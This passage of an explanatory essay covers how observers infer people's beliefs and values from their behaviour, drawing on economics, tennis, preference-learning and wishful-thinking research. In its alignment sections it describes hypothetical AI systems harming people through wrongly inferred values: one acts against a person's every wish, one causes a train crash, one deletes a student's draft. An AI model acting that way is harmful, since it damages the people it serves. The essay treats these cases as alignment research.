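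Economists usually get unique answers by adding two assumptions. The first is *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, so the observer can estimate those beliefs from what happens. The second is that the observer knows the reward for one action in every state. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction that set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. Researchers could then work out how much readers enjoyed the chapters from how often they read on.

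Rawat and Rust warn that the second assumption is "far from innocuous". Suppose a reader hates to stop at a cliffhanger, so that giving up there is worth −1. If the observer assumes it is worth zero, she will overestimate the value of the next chapter by 1. Her model will still fit the reader's past choices perfectly, but it may predict the wrong choices if the publisher removes the cliffhangers.

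Some questions don't require a unique reward function. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the logarithm of the policy gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the setting where the person was observed. So the observer could work out how much better or worse off the student would be studying every evening than going to the cinema every evening. Once the beliefs are fixed, all the reward functions that fit his behaviour differ only by potential shaping, whose bonuses cancel out and so change the value of both policies equally. But the proof assumes rational expectations, so if the student overestimates how much studying helps, the bonuses no longer cancel and the answer will be wrong.

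Road travel shows both the usefulness of such results and their limits. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted a reward function to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to improve route recommendations by 16–24% for the kinds of trip on which people had already shown their preferences. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a reward function that reproduces people's current routes may not predict what they would do after a new toll or a road closure. For instance, drivers might avoid a bridge because they dislike it or because they expect queues there. A toll that removed the queues would bring back only the drivers who had avoided the bridge because of them.

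### Tennis serves

Conversely, an observer who already knows a person's values can use their choices to infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where the server presumably wants to win the game. The observer can therefore set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and ask what the server must believe about each kind of serve to choose as he does.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this for ten pairings of elite players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to their right or at their body. The researchers used match records to estimate how likely each serve was to land in and, if it did, how likely the server was to win the point. They found that some directions worked better than others, depending on the score and the previous serves, and that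 players did not take full advantage of this. They calculated that the best sequence of directions would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, as long as Djokovic didn't notice the change and adapt.

They then estimated the beliefs that would make the players' actual serves sensible. Players vary their direction, but someone who always chooses the best serve would do this only if he thought the directions were equally good. The estimated beliefs therefore make the directions look more equal than they are. The researchers conclude that players serve badly mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they can't work out the best response to their beliefs.

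But the beliefs they estimated depended on how far ahead they assumed a player plans. The last two columns below give the chance of winning a service game implied by the estimated beliefs, first assuming the server plans for the whole game and then assuming the server thinks only about the current point.

| Server and receiver | Service games actually won | Belief if he plans for the whole game | Belief if he plans for the point |
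|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 81% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 72% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 85% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 72% | 85% |

If Andy Murray planned for the whole game, his serves suggest that he greatly underestimated his chances against Djokovic, but if he planned only for the point, they suggest that he judged his overall chances about right. Anderson and colleagues compared how well these two assumptions fitted the data, along with a third, that players think only about the current serve. Planning for the point fitted best for four of the ten pairings, thinking only about the current serve for three, and planning for the whole game for one. For the other two, a model that made no assumption about planning fitted better than all three.

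So the observer needs to know a player's decision rule as well as his goal. The next section explains why that rule is much harder to find when people reason badly. The tennis study also assumes what the player's reward is. If a player sometimes avoids his best serve to save energy or to keep it for a more important game, the method will attribute his restraint to a mistaken belief about the serve.

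### When the situation changes

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), the observer starts with much more knowledge. She knows what an AI system is trying to maximize and that it always chooses what it believes is best. She also knows that it is right about the effects of its actions in the setting where she has watched it. Even so, she may be unable to predict what it will do in other settings.

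Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether a patient does well. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of them naturally have a certain blood pressure, which we can call "normal". The AI system then starts to treat people who also take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. Two different pictures of how the treatments work would both explain everything the observer has seen:

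| | Patients who do well on A | Patients who do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, on either picture | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on the first picture | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the second picture | 80% | 40% |

The system has always chosen B. It will keep choosing B if it believes the first picture, but will switch to A if it believes the second. Its past behaviour doesn't show which it believes, because three of the five types never had normal blood pressure before.

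One of the two types with normal blood pressure does well on A, so A's success rate with the second drug must be at least 20%. It would be 80% if the three unknown types also did well. Both normal types do well on B, so B's success rate must be between 40% and 100%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this comparison gives the exact limit of what behaviour can show. In the simplest case, where the system knows nothing about an individual patient before choosing, the observer can rule out treatment d* if there is another treatment d for which

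$$P_d(\text{well},z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(\text{well},z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here z means that blood pressure is normal, and the probabilities come from the original setting. The left side is the lowest possible success rate of d after the change, and the right side is the highest possible success rate of d*. If no other treatment meets this condition, some picture that fits all the observations would lead the system to choose d*.

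The result is more encouraging when the new setting resembles the old one. If 95% of patients already had normal blood pressure, the remaining 5% could change each treatment's success rate by at most five percentage points. The observer could then rule out a treatment that did clearly worse among the 95%. The argument doesn't depend on the decision-maker being a machine, so it would also apply to a doctor who learned from the same patients.

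### Asking, paying and changing the odds

The most direct way to separate beliefs from values is to ask the person about one of them. If the woman who bets on the weather tells the observer rain is 20% likely, only the second description fits, and a pound must be worth 5 / 0.2 = 25 to her when it rains. Manski reviewed surveys that asked people for the percentage chance of events such as losing their job, and found that most were willing and able to answer.

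However, people tend to round their answers, which matters most when the probabilities are small, as with the lottery ticket. Asking is also a lot of work for choices over time. Even the small example with 10 states and three actions would take 270 questions, unless the observer has a belief model that lets her work out most of the answers from a few.

Economists often pay people to report their probabilities accurately, using a formula called a *scoring rule*. Under the quadratic rule, someone who reports a probability q receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If their real probability is p, they expect to receive

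$$p\,\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] + (1-p)\,\big[1-q^2\big]$$

The derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the payment is highest, on average, when q = p. But this is the best report only for someone who values each extra pound equally, and equally in both states. If a pound is worth k times as much when the event happens, the best report is

$$q = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

The woman thinks she has a 20% chance of falling ill, and a pound would be worth twice as much to her if she did, so q is 0.4 / 1.2, or 33%. The observer reached the same wrong answer from her bets, because a scoring rule is itself a set of bets. Paying people in raffle tickets for a single prize removes the problem that each extra pound may be worth less to them, but it does not help if the prize itself is worth more in illness than in health. So for events that affect a person's life, an unpaid answer may be more accurate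 than a paid one, provided the person has no reason to lie.

Another approach is to observe the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments determines the reward function, apart from a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two. When the university cancels the exam and the student's studying falls from 80% to 27% of evenings, the observer can tell that he prefers the cinema by 1. But if he hasn't heard that the exam is off, he will go on studying on 80% of evenings, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he enjoys it.

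The observer can separate belief and value in the case of illness if she finds a situation where she and the woman agree on the odds. Suppose the woman is thinking of joining a drug trial that they both know makes half of its participants ill. If the woman is indifferent between £100 if the drug makes her ill and £200 if it doesn't, a pound must be worth twice as much to her when she is ill. The observer can then return to the woman's original bets, in which £100 if ill was worth the same as £50 if well, and solve p × 2 × 100 = (1 − p) × 50 to get the correct probability of 20%. This works only if a pound is worth the same to the woman in an illness caused by the drug as in the one she might get next year.

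Schervish and his co-authors prove a general result of this kind, similar to an earlier one by the economist Edi Karni. They ask the person to imagine that a random device with known odds decides both the prize and the state. For example, a coin toss might decide whether she is ill with £100 or well with £200. Her preferences between such gambles show how much each prize is worth to her in each state, and her ordinary bets then reveal her probabilities. Neither step assumes that any prize is worth the same in every state. But nobody can offer her a coin toss that decides whether she will be ill, so the observer has to rely on what she says she would choose.

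## Can the split be recovered when the person reasons badly?

A drinks machine has two levers. The left one gives tea, the right one gives coffee, and every morning a woman presses the left one. She may want tea and know which lever gives it, or she may want coffee and think the left lever gives coffee.

Most people would drop the second explanation after a few mornings, because they assume that someone who wanted coffee would notice she kept getting tea and learn from her mistake. If she may never learn, it is hard to think of an observation that would show which drink she wants. Suppose the owner swaps the levers and labels them clearly, and she switches to the lever now labelled "tea". Both a tea drinker who reads labels correctly and a coffee drinker who always reads them the wrong way round would do that. If she says she wants tea, she may have mixed up the two words. Smiling as she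 drinks is evidence that she likes the drink only if we assume that people smile at what they like.

Suppose an observer starts out 50% sure that the woman wants tea, and thinks that 5% of people have the levers back to front and never find out. After one press of the left lever, the observer is 95% sure. After a thousand presses she is still 95% sure, because both explanations fit every press equally well. If she assumes instead that a mistaken person has a 10% chance of noticing each day, that assumption lets her become 99.8% sure after 30 mornings of left presses.

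*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what an observer can infer when the person does learn. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, she can in general work out which action the person prefers in each state, but nothing more. The observer could tell that a woman prefers tea, but not whether the woman would climb a flight of stairs to get it. Under a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann-rationality, the paper bounds the error in the whole reward function, and the bounds depend on how often the person visits each state.

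### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of the lever problem. They use the word *planner* for everything that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including false beliefs, biases, forgetfulness and a failure to think ahead. If p is a planner and R a reward function, p(R) is the policy that results. A *decomposition* of a policy π is any pair (p, R) for which

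$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. So the woman at the machine might care only about collecting stamps, and have a planner that makes her press the tea lever whatever she cares about.

Even a rational person's choices don't reveal beliefs and values separately, but an observer can often make progress by watching that person in different environments. This may not help when the person reasons badly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so she knows what the person would do in every situation, including how they would answer any question. She has nothing left to observe, and every reward function still fits what she knows.

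Bayes' rule shows what is missing. The probability of the behaviour, given a reward function, is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

The observer can't calculate this without P(p), her prior over planners. If she thinks each planner is as likely as a counterpart that pursues the opposite of what it is given, then R and −R remain equally probable whatever the person does. The observer who watched the man choose between cafés avoided this problem because all four of her hypotheses assumed that he tends to walk towards what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as a preference or a mistake and observers can't infer them from behaviour alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't work out how things ought to be solely from how they are.

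A planner also combines a person's beliefs with how she chooses actions given those beliefs, and this kind of inference often needs to separate the two. A coffee drinker who presses the tea lever on the left may have a false belief about the levers, or she may know which is which and press the left one out of habit. Telling her which lever makes coffee would help only in the first case. Rawat and Rust report that there has been little work so far on whether people choose badly because their beliefs are irrational or because they can't work out the best action.

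### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, would not identify a person's real values. They argue this even though it seems needlessly complicated to suppose that the coffee drinker misreads every label, confuses the words and smiles at drinks she dislikes.

They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, which is called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then construct three *degenerate* decompositions, which fit the person's behaviour perfectly but are useless or harmful as accounts of what the person wants:

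| What the person values | Planner | What an AI system serving these values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every reward is 0 | *Indifferent*: produces the person's actual behaviour whatever the rewards are | Have no reason to do one thing rather than another |
| Doing exactly what they do: 1 for the action they take, 0 for any other | *Greedy*: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep the person acting as they do now, mistakes included |
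| Not doing what they do: −1 for the action they take, 0 for any other | *Anti-greedy*: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Try to stop the person from doing whatever they would have done |

A program for any of these pairs needs a description of the person's policy and a few extra lines. No other decomposition can be much shorter, because anyone who has a program for p and R can get the policy by applying one to the other. If K is the length of the shortest program and c is a small number, then

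$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations.

There is also a *reversed* pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If (p, R) is the correct decomposition, then

$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

So the pair (−p, −R) fits equally well. It describes someone who hates everything the person loves and always acts against their own interests, like the coffee drinker at the drinks machine who has everything backwards. The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer than the correct one, and an AI system that acted on it would work against the person in everything.

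Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex could rule out the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that other bad pairs would pass. For instance, a pair could use the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half, which would divide the complexity between the planner and the rewards. They also consider measures of simplicity that count a program's running time as well as its length. The indifferent pair does just as well on these, and so do the other two if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards.

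### How much of the argument is proved

The first theorem is proved, but the argument about simplicity depends on which programming language is used to measure the length of a program. Someone could invent a language in which the correct decomposition is written as a single 0 and every other one takes thousands of pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a planner, take only short programs. Their proofs hold for any language that meets this requirement. They give good reasons to think ordinary languages do, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

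The choice of language matters even for the reversed pair. In a common version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the reversed pair takes five more bits than the correct one in one language, it is 32 times less likely. But in another language, with a short word for "avoid" and a long one for "seek", the reversed pair might be five bits shorter, and we can't learn which language to use from anything the person does.

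The least secure step is the claim that the correct decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and support it in three ways. First, a correct account of someone's biases would contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for things after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about which behaviour is rational, so any account has to include a choice between their views. Third, centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for finding the correct decomposition.

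These are good reasons to think that the correct decomposition is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the person's behaviour, which is also very complex. If our brains work by combining values with a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for our behaviour might consist of those two parts. A degenerate pair built from that program would then be slightly longer than the correct pair.

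The argument might also imply that physicists can't find real laws by looking for simple ones, which they do seem to do. A physicist could "explain" everything that happens in the universe with a single law that lists all the events, and this law would be no more complex than the shortest description of those events. One difference from inferring values is that a physicist who wants predictions can use any theory that correctly predicts every possible observation. All the decompositions predict the woman's behaviour equally well, but someone who wants to bring her a drink needs to know which one is right.

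The case against simplicity is strong but incomplete. It shows that the difference in complexity between the correct values and terrible ones may be tiny and may depend on the language used to describe them, but not that the terrible ones are always simpler.

### What a wrong answer could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly an AI system could do if it knew nothing about the person's reward function. They measure this by *regret*, which is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy the system follows. They use a bound from earlier research on corrupted rewards. Under this bound, for every policy there is some reward function that makes its regret at least half the largest regret any policy could have for any reward function.

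The reversed reward function gives a quick proof. Take any reward function R, and suppose that the returns of different policies range from a worst value of m to a best value of M. A policy with return v has a regret of M − v. If the true reward function is −R, every return changes sign, and the policy's regret is v − m. Then

$$(M - v) + (v - m) = M - m$$

At least one of the two regrets must be half of M − m or more. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound.

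Suppose a robot has to bring the woman a drink, and the one she wants is worth 1 to her and the other −1. A robot that always brings tea has a regret of 0 if she wants tea and 2 if she wants coffee. A robot that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever she wants, and no policy can guarantee less.

This is a worst case over all possible values, including ones that nobody holds, so it does not mean that the robot will probably do badly. If it is 95% sure that she wants tea and brings tea, its expected regret is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The 95% is assumed here, and the theorem leaves open how well an AI system could do with good normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient.

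Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, accept the result and study what happens when an AI system's values are nearly right. In one of their examples, the system controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible outcomes. The best is that both trains go straight on, which people value at 0.9. They value a crash at 0. The system agrees with them about the three safe outcomes but values a crash at 1. As it becomes better at getting what it values, a crash becomes almost certain. The paper proves that if people consider no outcome perfect, an error about a single outcome can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

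Like the bound on regret, this result shows what is possible, not what is likely. Most errors about a single outcome, such as valuing a crash at 0.1, would do much less harm. But the result does mean that normative assumptions that give the right answer in nearly every case may not be safe for a very powerful system. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard a system optimizes, instead of relying only on training before deployment.

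### Learning how a person goes wrong

Poor reasoning does not by itself prevent an observer from recovering the split. *Human irrationality* gives the example of someone who must pass near a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person would stay away whichever reward was larger, so their choice reveals nothing about which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from the optimist than from the rational person.

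The difficulty is finding out what the person's biases are. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. He probably underestimated the work, but he might have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If a developer wrongly assumes that his problem is impatience, she may conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and her AI system might delete his draft so that he can write it again.

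Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were optimal, some were short-sighted and some were tempted by nearby rewards. Others were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, which is a kind of false belief. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their moves with some randomness, following the Boltzmann formula.

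One method trained a neural network on 7,000 examples of behaviour, along with the true rewards, to learn how the person turned rewards into behaviour. The researchers then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 new cases. A second method used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal person, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the behaviour. For comparison, the researchers tried networks built on the assumption that the person was optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and one that was adjusted together with the rewards but not first trained to imitate an optimal person.

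They judged each method by how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would earn if it used the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted people's moves in new grids:

| Method | Reward earned, average over all 12 kinds of people | Moves predicted correctly, for the optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
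| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start from rationality, then adjust | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Adjust everything, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The method with no normative assumption predicted the person's actions best, but what it learned about their values was almost worthless. Adding a rough assumption that people are fairly rational raised the reward from 2.6% to 86.4%.

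The results for learning biases are less encouraging than the averages suggest, because the neural network was a poor planner. When the person was optimal, an exact calculation of rational planning, used in place of the network, earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact calculation also did better for overconfident people, by 97.5% to 82.1%, even though it ignored their overconfidence, because a person who takes a dangerous route to the best square still shows where that square is. But when overconfident people also chose noisily, the exact calculation earned only 8.7%, compared with 79.2% for the network.

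All the people were simulated, and better networks might change the comparison. The approach also assumes that people plan the same way in similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. At the drinks machine, the observer could offer the woman £10 to fetch a cup of tea. If she presses the left lever, she probably knows what it gives. But the observer has to assume that she wants the £10 and that she reads the levers the same way when choosing for herself. Reddy and colleagues relied on similar assumptions when they used tasks with known goals to work out what players thought their controls did.

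### Looking inside the mind

The theorem concerns behaviour, so another reply is to look at how the person produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet rather than folding. Only one possible pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing as if he has that pair. Her call fits two sets of values that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and, judging by the cards, expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose.

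If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The two programs do the same thing in this hand, but we could tell from the code which one is written to win money.

This works only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no names. Suppose a scientist finds a signal in Alice's brain that gets stronger as her cards get better, and that makes her call when it is strong. There are two ways to read this. The natural one is that the signal is her belief that she will win, and she wants to win. The other is that her beliefs are back to front, so the signal is her belief that she will lose, and she wants to lose. To rule out the second reading, the scientist has to assume that people's beliefs usually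 bear some relation to the truth. This is much weaker and easier to accept than assuming that people are rational, but it is still a normative assumption. The researcher Steven Byrnes raised the general difficulty in an online exchange with Armstrong, asking whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without some way to get from a brain state to the beliefs, preferences and biases it contains.

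In his later research agenda, Armstrong tries to specify what we should look for. He starts from *partial preferences*, the simple comparisons people make in their heads, such as "I'd rather have tea than coffee". According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, a sympathetic commentary, each comparison has a context, the mental model the person was using when they made it. The agenda then sorts the comparisons into levels, since people also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to care less about money. It combines them from the highest level down, and each level can change how the lower ones are combined. The result is a single function that scores whole histories of the world.

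Under the agenda, what the woman at the drinks machine imagines would clearly show what she wants, even though her behaviour is the same in either case. If she imagines coffee as the better option and imagines that the left lever will produce it, she wants coffee and has a false belief. If she imagines tea as better, she wants tea.

However, the agenda's answer depends on defining preferences as these comparisons. That definition is reasonable, but no observation requires it. Someone might picture a cigarette as the better option every hour and still deny that they want to smoke. Under the agenda, the denial can count as a higher-level preference, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give it. Researchers would also need to identify these comparisons in a real brain, or ask about them without creating preferences that the person didn't have before. The agenda is a plan for research,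 and nobody has shown that it works.

### Agreement about mistakes

People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. If a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can capture it without losing anything in return, nearly everyone who knows the game will say that she overlooked the threat, not that she wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines.

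A developer could therefore collect people's judgements about which actions are mistakes and train an AI system to judge actions similarly. This should be enough to exclude the worst decompositions, because hardly anyone would agree that the woman at the machine has spent years failing to get coffee, or that she wants nothing at all. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they compared their program's explanations of a walk to a café with people's explanations.

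But widely shared assumptions can still be wrong. If nearly everyone underestimates how much habit affects what people buy, a system trained on their judgements will make the same mistake and treat habits as preferences.

People also agree less in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people's answers fit no consistent set of utilities. Some changed their minds after hearing the opposing argument. A developer who relied on such judgements would have to decide whose to use, and whether to ask people before or after they heard the argument. She could ask each person to identify their own mistakes, but people tend not to notice their own biases, and what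 they say about their values can depend on the order of the questions.

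## What happens when values shape beliefs and beliefs shape values?

An observer can model a person's beliefs before inferring their values only if she can work out the beliefs without knowing the values. Lang and Forré assume that she can. In their linear belief models, the strength a person perceives each feature to have depends only on what the person has observed, and the developer knows this relationship before inferring any values. Lang and Forré do not suggest extending the models to perceptions that depend on values.

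People who badly want something to be true may find it easier to believe, and what they want may change as they learn more about it. In either case, an observer can't infer the person's beliefs first and their values afterwards.

### Hoping for sunshine

Suppose a woman scores a holiday plan after reading a vague weather forecast. Someone who didn't care about the weather would put the strength of sunshine at 0.5. The woman is prone to wishful thinking, so she perceives it as 0.5 + 0.1R, where R is how much she values sunshine. If R is 2, she perceives a strength of 0.7 and scores the plan at 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. An observer who assumes that she perceives 0.5 infers that sunshine is worth 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8 to her, which is 40% too high.

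An observer who knew about the wishful thinking would solve the correct equation instead:

$$(0.5+0.1R)\,R = 1.4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R^2+5R-14=0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (R-2)(R+7)=0$$

So R is either 2 or −7. If R were −7, the woman would hate sunshine and perceive it at a strength of −0.2, and the two minus signs would cancel. The observer can rule out −7 only if perceived strength cannot be negative, but Lang and Forré's general theory allows negative strengths.

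Excluding negative strengths doesn't help with things the woman dislikes. Suppose the feature is rain, the formula is the same, and she rates the plan −0.4. She might value rain at −1 and perceive it at 0.4, or value it at −4 and perceive it at 0.1. Both give −0.4, so she may hardly mind rain, or she may hate it so much that she has convinced herself there will be little. Even an observer who knows the formula exactly can't tell which.

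The observer could ask the woman how much rain she expects. If the answer is 0.4, rain is worth −1 to the woman, and if it is 0.1, rain is worth −4. The observer doesn't need to know why the woman believes this, as long as the answer is honest. But, as with the man at lunch, the answer would cover only this occasion.

### Do people see what they want to see?

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides some good evidence that what people want to be true affects what they believe. In five experiments, a total of 1,714 participants had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were less likely to identify a threatening pattern correctly. The researchers decided which patterns were threatening, so the participants' earlier opinions can't easily explain the difference.

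The effect was larger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Engelmann and colleagues also offered people more money for correct answers, but this reduced the effect only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. This suggests many participants really misjudged the patterns. If they had recognised a threatening pattern and merely disliked saying so, more money should have persuaded them to say it in every case.

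People showed no wishful thinking about patterns that could lead to monetary gains. The formula in the holiday example may therefore describe beliefs about rain better than beliefs about sunshine. A developer who assumed that people are equally wishful about good and bad things could misestimate what they like.

These experiments don't show how much wishful thinking affects the people who rate AI systems. Raters who check a stranger's code have little to fear from a bug, so wishful thinking may hardly affect their ratings. It seems more likely when people judge advice about their own health or savings.

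The evidence about politics is weaker. *Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) tested it with tables of data that are easy to misread. Suppose crime fell in 200 of the 300 cities that banned handguns in public, and in 80 of the 100 cities that didn't. The ban looks successful at a glance because 200 is more than 80, but crime fell in only 67% of the cities with a ban and in 80% of the others. The paper reported that people who were good with numbers were the most biased when such data had political implications. Perhaps they used their skill only when they disliked the answer the data seemed to give at first glance.

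Other researchers have often failed to find this "motivated numeracy" effect. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reports motivated reasoning, but not more of it among people who were good with numbers. In *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that this study differed from his in sample size and in how much participants varied in numerical skill and ideology. One co-author of the study agreed that they shouldn't have called it a replication.

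But *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four more studies that did not find the effect. They include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose authors set their plan in advance, and a study by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues that asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration policy. A fifth study, from 2023, took account of criticisms of earlier replications and still did not find the effect.

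Even a reliable effect of this kind would not prove that values were distorting beliefs. Someone who has read a lot about gun control has reason to doubt a single table that contradicts everything else they know. Their prior beliefs, rather than their values, might therefore explain how they interpret the table.

### Optimism that pays for itself

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) gives a formal account of why values might affect beliefs. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads them into worse decisions. In the theory, people's beliefs strike the best balance between this happiness and the harm from worse decisions, although nobody chooses their beliefs consciously.

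In the simplest case, someone makes a decision today and gets the result tomorrow. Their beliefs are the ones that maximize

$$W = \tfrac12\sum_s \hat\pi_s\,u(c_s) + \tfrac12\sum_s \pi_s\,u(c_s)$$

π_s is the true probability of outcome s, π̂_s is the probability the person assigns to it, c_s is the money they end up with in that outcome, and u is the utility of that money. The first half of the formula is the pleasure the person gets today from anticipating the result, and the second is the average pleasure from the result itself. The person makes the decision that looks best according to π̂, so false beliefs affect both halves.

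Suppose a man can stake any share of his savings on a bet. He has a 60% chance of winning as much as he stakes, and otherwise he loses the stake. His utility is the logarithm of his wealth, which means that if he thinks his chance of winning is q, his best stake is a share 2q − 1 of his savings. The utilities below are multiplied by 100 and measured from what he would have without betting:

| His belief about his chance of winning | Share of savings he stakes | Utility he expects today | Utility he gets on average tomorrow | Average of the two |
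|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 65% | 30% | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 40% | 8.2 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 82% | 64% | 22.2 | −11.2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 36.8 | −29.1 | 3.8 |

When his belief rises from 60% to 65%, he gains 2.6 today and loses only about 0.5 tomorrow. The loss is small because a stake of 20% is the best, and stakes close to it are nearly as good. For small errors, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so it eventually catches up with the gain. The average is highest when he believes his chance is about 82%.

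An observer who sees him stake 64% of his savings and assumes he knows the odds will conclude that he minds losing money much less than he does. If she accepts the theory, she can avoid this mistake without a separate belief model, because his utilities and the true odds determine his beliefs.

Values and evidence don't always determine a person's beliefs uniquely, however. Brunnermeier and Parker give an example in which identical people trade a risky asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. At the price where buyers and sellers balance, 78% of people believe the chance is 82%, and they buy the asset. The other 22% believe it is 38%, and they bet against it. Nobody believes the true probability. Both beliefs give the same average happiness, so an observer who knew everyone's values and evidence still couldn't predict which one a given person held.

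The theory also implies that people should be more accurate when their mistakes have worse consequences for them. Brunnermeier and Parker point to professionals such as weather forecasters, whose predictions are very accurate. The experiments with shocks give this implication less support. In an earlier version of that work, Engelmann and Lebreton (2019) found that higher pay for accuracy did not significantly reduce wishful thinking, and the later version found a reduction only where effort helped. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory also implies wishful thinking about gains, which the participants did not show.

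### Finding out what you want

Beliefs can also affect values. People say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it." The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally. They think that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them in the usual way, using feelings such as pleasure and disgust as evidence. (The next section considers whether desires are themselves a kind of belief.)

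In one example, someone tries escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that he values them. He then hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When he learns that they are healthy, he raises it again without feeling anything, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he realises that he would be disgusted by any insect in his mouth. His disgust doesn't show much about how he values escamoles in particular, so he partly reverses the earlier reduction.

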